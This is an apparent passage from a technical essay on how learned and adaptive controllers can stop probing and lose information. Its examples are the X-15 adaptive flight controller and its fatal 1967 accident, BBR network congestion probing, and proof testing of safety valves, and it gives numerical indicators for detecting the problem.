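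Planned rollouts are cautious too. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for learned liquid cooling, sets out a path from simulation to a small physical test rig and then to "shadow mode" in a real data centre. In shadow mode, the learned controller receives live measurements and computes its decisions, but the existing controller keeps running the plant. Operators can see where the two disagree without any risk. However, even a long period in shadow mode provides no new evidence about how the plant responds to actions that the existing controller never takes. That evidence can only come from the next stage, in which the learned controller has limited control of non-critical equipment.

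### An aircraft controller that probed by oscillating

Some hand-designed systems probe continuously. One of the first flew on the X-15, an American rocket plane that reached an altitude of 108 kilometres. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin upper air and a strong effect lower down, so the right feedback gain changed greatly within a few minutes.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller found this gain without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability. A device called the gain changer monitored the oscillation and lowered the gain whenever the amplitude exceeded a preset level. The oscillation served as a permanent probing signal. If the control surfaces became more effective, it grew and the gain fell.

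The controller was away from this critical gain most of the time. The mechanical linkage had some slack, which absorbed small movements. When the aircraft was flying quietly, the gain changer detected no oscillation and kept raising the gain. The next movement large enough to take up the slack then shook the controls briefly. This is passivity observed in flight, and it resembles bursting, since the gain drifted during a quiet period and the problem appeared only when a disturbance came. Engineers largely eliminated the shaking by slowing the actuators and making the gain fall faster. Vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's commands caused the opposite error, because the gain changer could respond to them as if they were the oscillation and lower the gain too far.

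Pilots usually didn't notice either error, and the system worked well enough for 65 flights. For flights out of the atmosphere, pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s because it damped unwanted motion earlier during re-entry.

The last of those flights, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams lost reliable control, drifted off heading and entered a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up.

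Barshi and colleagues say that the untested experiment started the accident and that structural loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also blame ground control and the aircraft's design for failing to alert Adams to the malfunctions. Adams was supposed to switch off the adaptive controller when he changed to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation.

The adaptive method failed in this accident because its probing signal stopped carrying information, not because the controller had become passive. NASA explains, from incidents on two flights, that very large commands could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation that the gain changer needed to detect. The gain then rose past its critical value, and the oscillation grew until the actuators, now at their speed limit, sustained it. A system that probes near instability needs an independent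 check that stops adaptation when its actuators saturate.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket nevertheless borrows concepts from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

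### Probing for network capacity

A computer that sends a large file over the internet has to choose a sending rate when the capacity of the path is unknown. If it sends 100 megabits per second and all the data arrives, the capacity could be 100 or 1,000, and only a higher rate would show which.

BBR, a protocol that carries a large volume of internet traffic, solves this with regular probes. Cardwell, Swett and Beshay (2026), in *BBR Congestion Control*, specify its third version, which repeats four phases:

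| Phase | Sending rate, as a share of the estimated capacity | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down | 90% | The queue in the network has drained |
| Cruise | 100% | The next probe is due |
| Refill | 100% | After one round trip |
| Up | 125% | Deliveries stop growing, or losses exceed 2% |

The sender waits at most two to three seconds between probes, chosen at random, and can wait less on some paths. It can raise its rate by about a quarter in each round trip of the "up" phase, so it needs roughly four round trips to find the new limit if capacity doubles. The capacity estimate is the highest delivery rate in the current and previous cycles, so an old maximum normally expires within seconds. The first version of BBR also probed at 125 per cent, in one phase of a fixed cycle, as *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) describes.

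BBR also needs the delay of an empty path, which it can't measure while its own data are queuing. If it has measured no lower delay for five seconds, it halves the data in transit for at least 200 milliseconds, which reduces overall throughput by about 2 per cent. Such frequent tests are acceptable on a network because a failed one does little harm. The sender can retransmit the lost data and slow down again, whereas a controller can't reverse the damage if a test burns out a motor.

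These probes prevent passivity only if the sender has enough data to fill the path. Cardwell and colleagues acknowledge that BBR performs poorly with persistently limited traffic, such as a low-latency video call. If a call uses 3 megabits per second on a path that BBR once measured at 50, BBR keeps the old estimate because the call never sends enough to test it. If the capacity then falls to 10, the call continues as before, and the error appears only when the application tries to send more.

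Learned congestion controllers have mixed results. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) tested several on paths whose capacity and delay changed over time. Orca did not respond to one increase in capacity, and Sage had the lowest average performance. Cubic, an older hand-designed method that probes for capacity, performed best, with BBR close behind. However, the failures may have had a cause other than passivity, because the path's delay also changed and Orca treats any rise above the lowest delay it has seen as a sign of congestion.

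Hand-designed rules can make the same mistake. *CCLab* (2026) searched for network conditions in which controllers perform badly. In some of these, the hand-designed protocol TCP LP failed to use new capacity because old data in the queue kept the delay high, while Orca used 93 per cent of the capacity. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) studied a language model as the controller and summarised its behaviour in a few rules. One was to probe every 1.5 to 2 seconds while the connection was stable, using much smaller steps than BBR's. In one case the step was an increase of less than 1 per cent.

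Probing thus seems to matter more than whether a controller was learned. But conditions changed repeatedly in the experiments with Orca and Sage, so they don't show what these controllers would do after hours of steady traffic.

### What field trials have not measured

The evidence from the other systems has the same gap. An X-15 flight lasted about 12 minutes, and Luo and colleagues ran their trials between seasons, when the weather varied a lot. No one in these cases followed a learned controller through a long steady period and then measured its response to a change.

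Routine maintenance could provide such a test. Luo and colleagues explain that dirt and mineral scale reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and that cleaning the heat exchanger restores it at once. Operators of several similar plants could let only half of the controllers probe, clean all the heat exchangers after a quiet season, and record how long each controller takes to adjust its model. Every plant needs this cleaning anyway, and it is a harmless change with a known date.

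### Indicators of passivity

Operators can look for passivity in their own records without waiting for such a trial. One indicator is the smallest eigenvalue of the recent information matrix, which is the sum of φφᵀ over a window of recent data, divided by the noise variance. It measures how much information the data contain in the direction they cover worst.

For the heating valve that follows the weather, suppose the window has 1,000 readings of outdoor cold and valve opening, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the noise variance is 1. If the valve follows the weather exactly, the smallest eigenvalue is zero. If it also moves independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue is about 5 and the largest is about 2,000. The standard error is then 0.45 in the worst direction and 0.02 in the best. Moving the valve three units from its usual position once, on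 a day of average weather, would raise the smallest eigenvalue to about 9. The signals need consistent scaling, because switching from degrees to tenths of a degree would change the eigenvalues.

A second indicator is growth in the variance of the estimated parameters. An operator can record the variance after commissioning and set an alarm at, say, four times that value. The alarm works only if the model allows for drift or discounts old data. Disagreement between neural networks, the usual substitute for the variance, can be misleadingly low. If every network ignores the controller's settings, as Luo and colleagues' early models often did, they will all predict that those settings have no effect. Testing the model's response to each setting is also a useful check.

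Operators can also compare tracking error, input energy (the average squared input) and the model's prediction errors with their expected values. Each is ambiguous alone, but together they distinguish between several conditions. The table gives average squared values for the integrator with a gain of 1, a noise variance of 1 and a controller that normally cancels each deviation completely.

| Condition | Tracking error | Input energy | Prediction error |
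| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calmer disturbances, with half the usual standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plant's gain has halved | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Controller corrects only a fifth of each deviation | 2.78 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Actuator can no longer go beyond 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Low input energy is harmless in the second row because the disturbances are also small. In the fourth row it comes with a large tracking error and a normal prediction error, which is the pattern of a controller that has turned off. An average over 200 independent readings has a standard error of about 10 per cent, so this pattern would soon be detectable. Values that are too good are also worth checking, because Luo and colleagues found sensors stuck at one reading, which could look like very calm conditions.

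None of these signals can reveal the fault in the last row, the weakened actuator from the earlier emergency. The only warning is the time since the controller last used each part of the actuator's range. To track this, the operator divides the range into bands and records when the plant last received a command in each band and responded correctly. The record must use the applied commands instead of the proposed ones, as with estimation behind a safety filter.

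Such a record can cover individual settings and perhaps pairs of them, but not every combination. Even with four values for each continuous setting, BCOOLER had about ten million combinations before constraints. Trying one every five minutes would take 95 years. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations matter, such as full cooling with one pump out of service.

### Proof tests

Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective systems, has long dealt with equipment that is almost never used. An emergency valve may stay open for years and then have to close once. Operators can't tell during normal operation whether it has seized, so they move it on a schedule, which they call a proof test.

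Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, and each test finds and repairs any fault. The probability that the valve has failed by time t after a test is 1 − exp(−λt), or about λt when this is small. It rises from zero to about λτ over a test interval τ, so its average is about

λτ / 2

This is the probability that the valve won't work if an emergency comes at a random moment. The table uses the exact formulas and a fault rate of 0.02 per year, or one fault in 50 years of service.

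| Test interval | Average probability of an undetected fault | Probability just before the next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| 1 year | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 years | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 20 years | 17.6% | 33.0% |

Even a valve that fails this rarely has a one in three chance of being useless after 20 years without a test.

Real tests miss some faults. Operators often move a valve only part of the way to avoid interrupting production, which shows that it isn't stuck but doesn't show that it can close fully. If yearly tests find 90 per cent of faults and the rest accumulate over 20 years, the average probability of failure is about 2.9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the tests found every fault. Testing monthly would reduce it only to about 2.1 per cent, because most of the remaining risk comes from faults that these tests can't find. Small probing signals have the same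 limitation, so a thorough test every few years may be more useful than many gentle ones.

The same schedule can include tests of a learned controller's large commands and of its backup. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the backup needed no separate tests because it was the rule-based controller, which ran the plant every other day. If a learned controller took over permanently, the backup would need scheduled tests.

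As with the earlier test schedules, the main difficulty is knowing the fault rate. Pooling test results across many similar plants can at least put an upper bound on it. If 20 plants each pass a thorough yearly test for five years, they have run for 100 plant-years without a fault, so the rate is below 0.03 per year with 95 per cent confidence. With yearly tests, the average probability of an undetected fault is then at most about 1.5 per cent.
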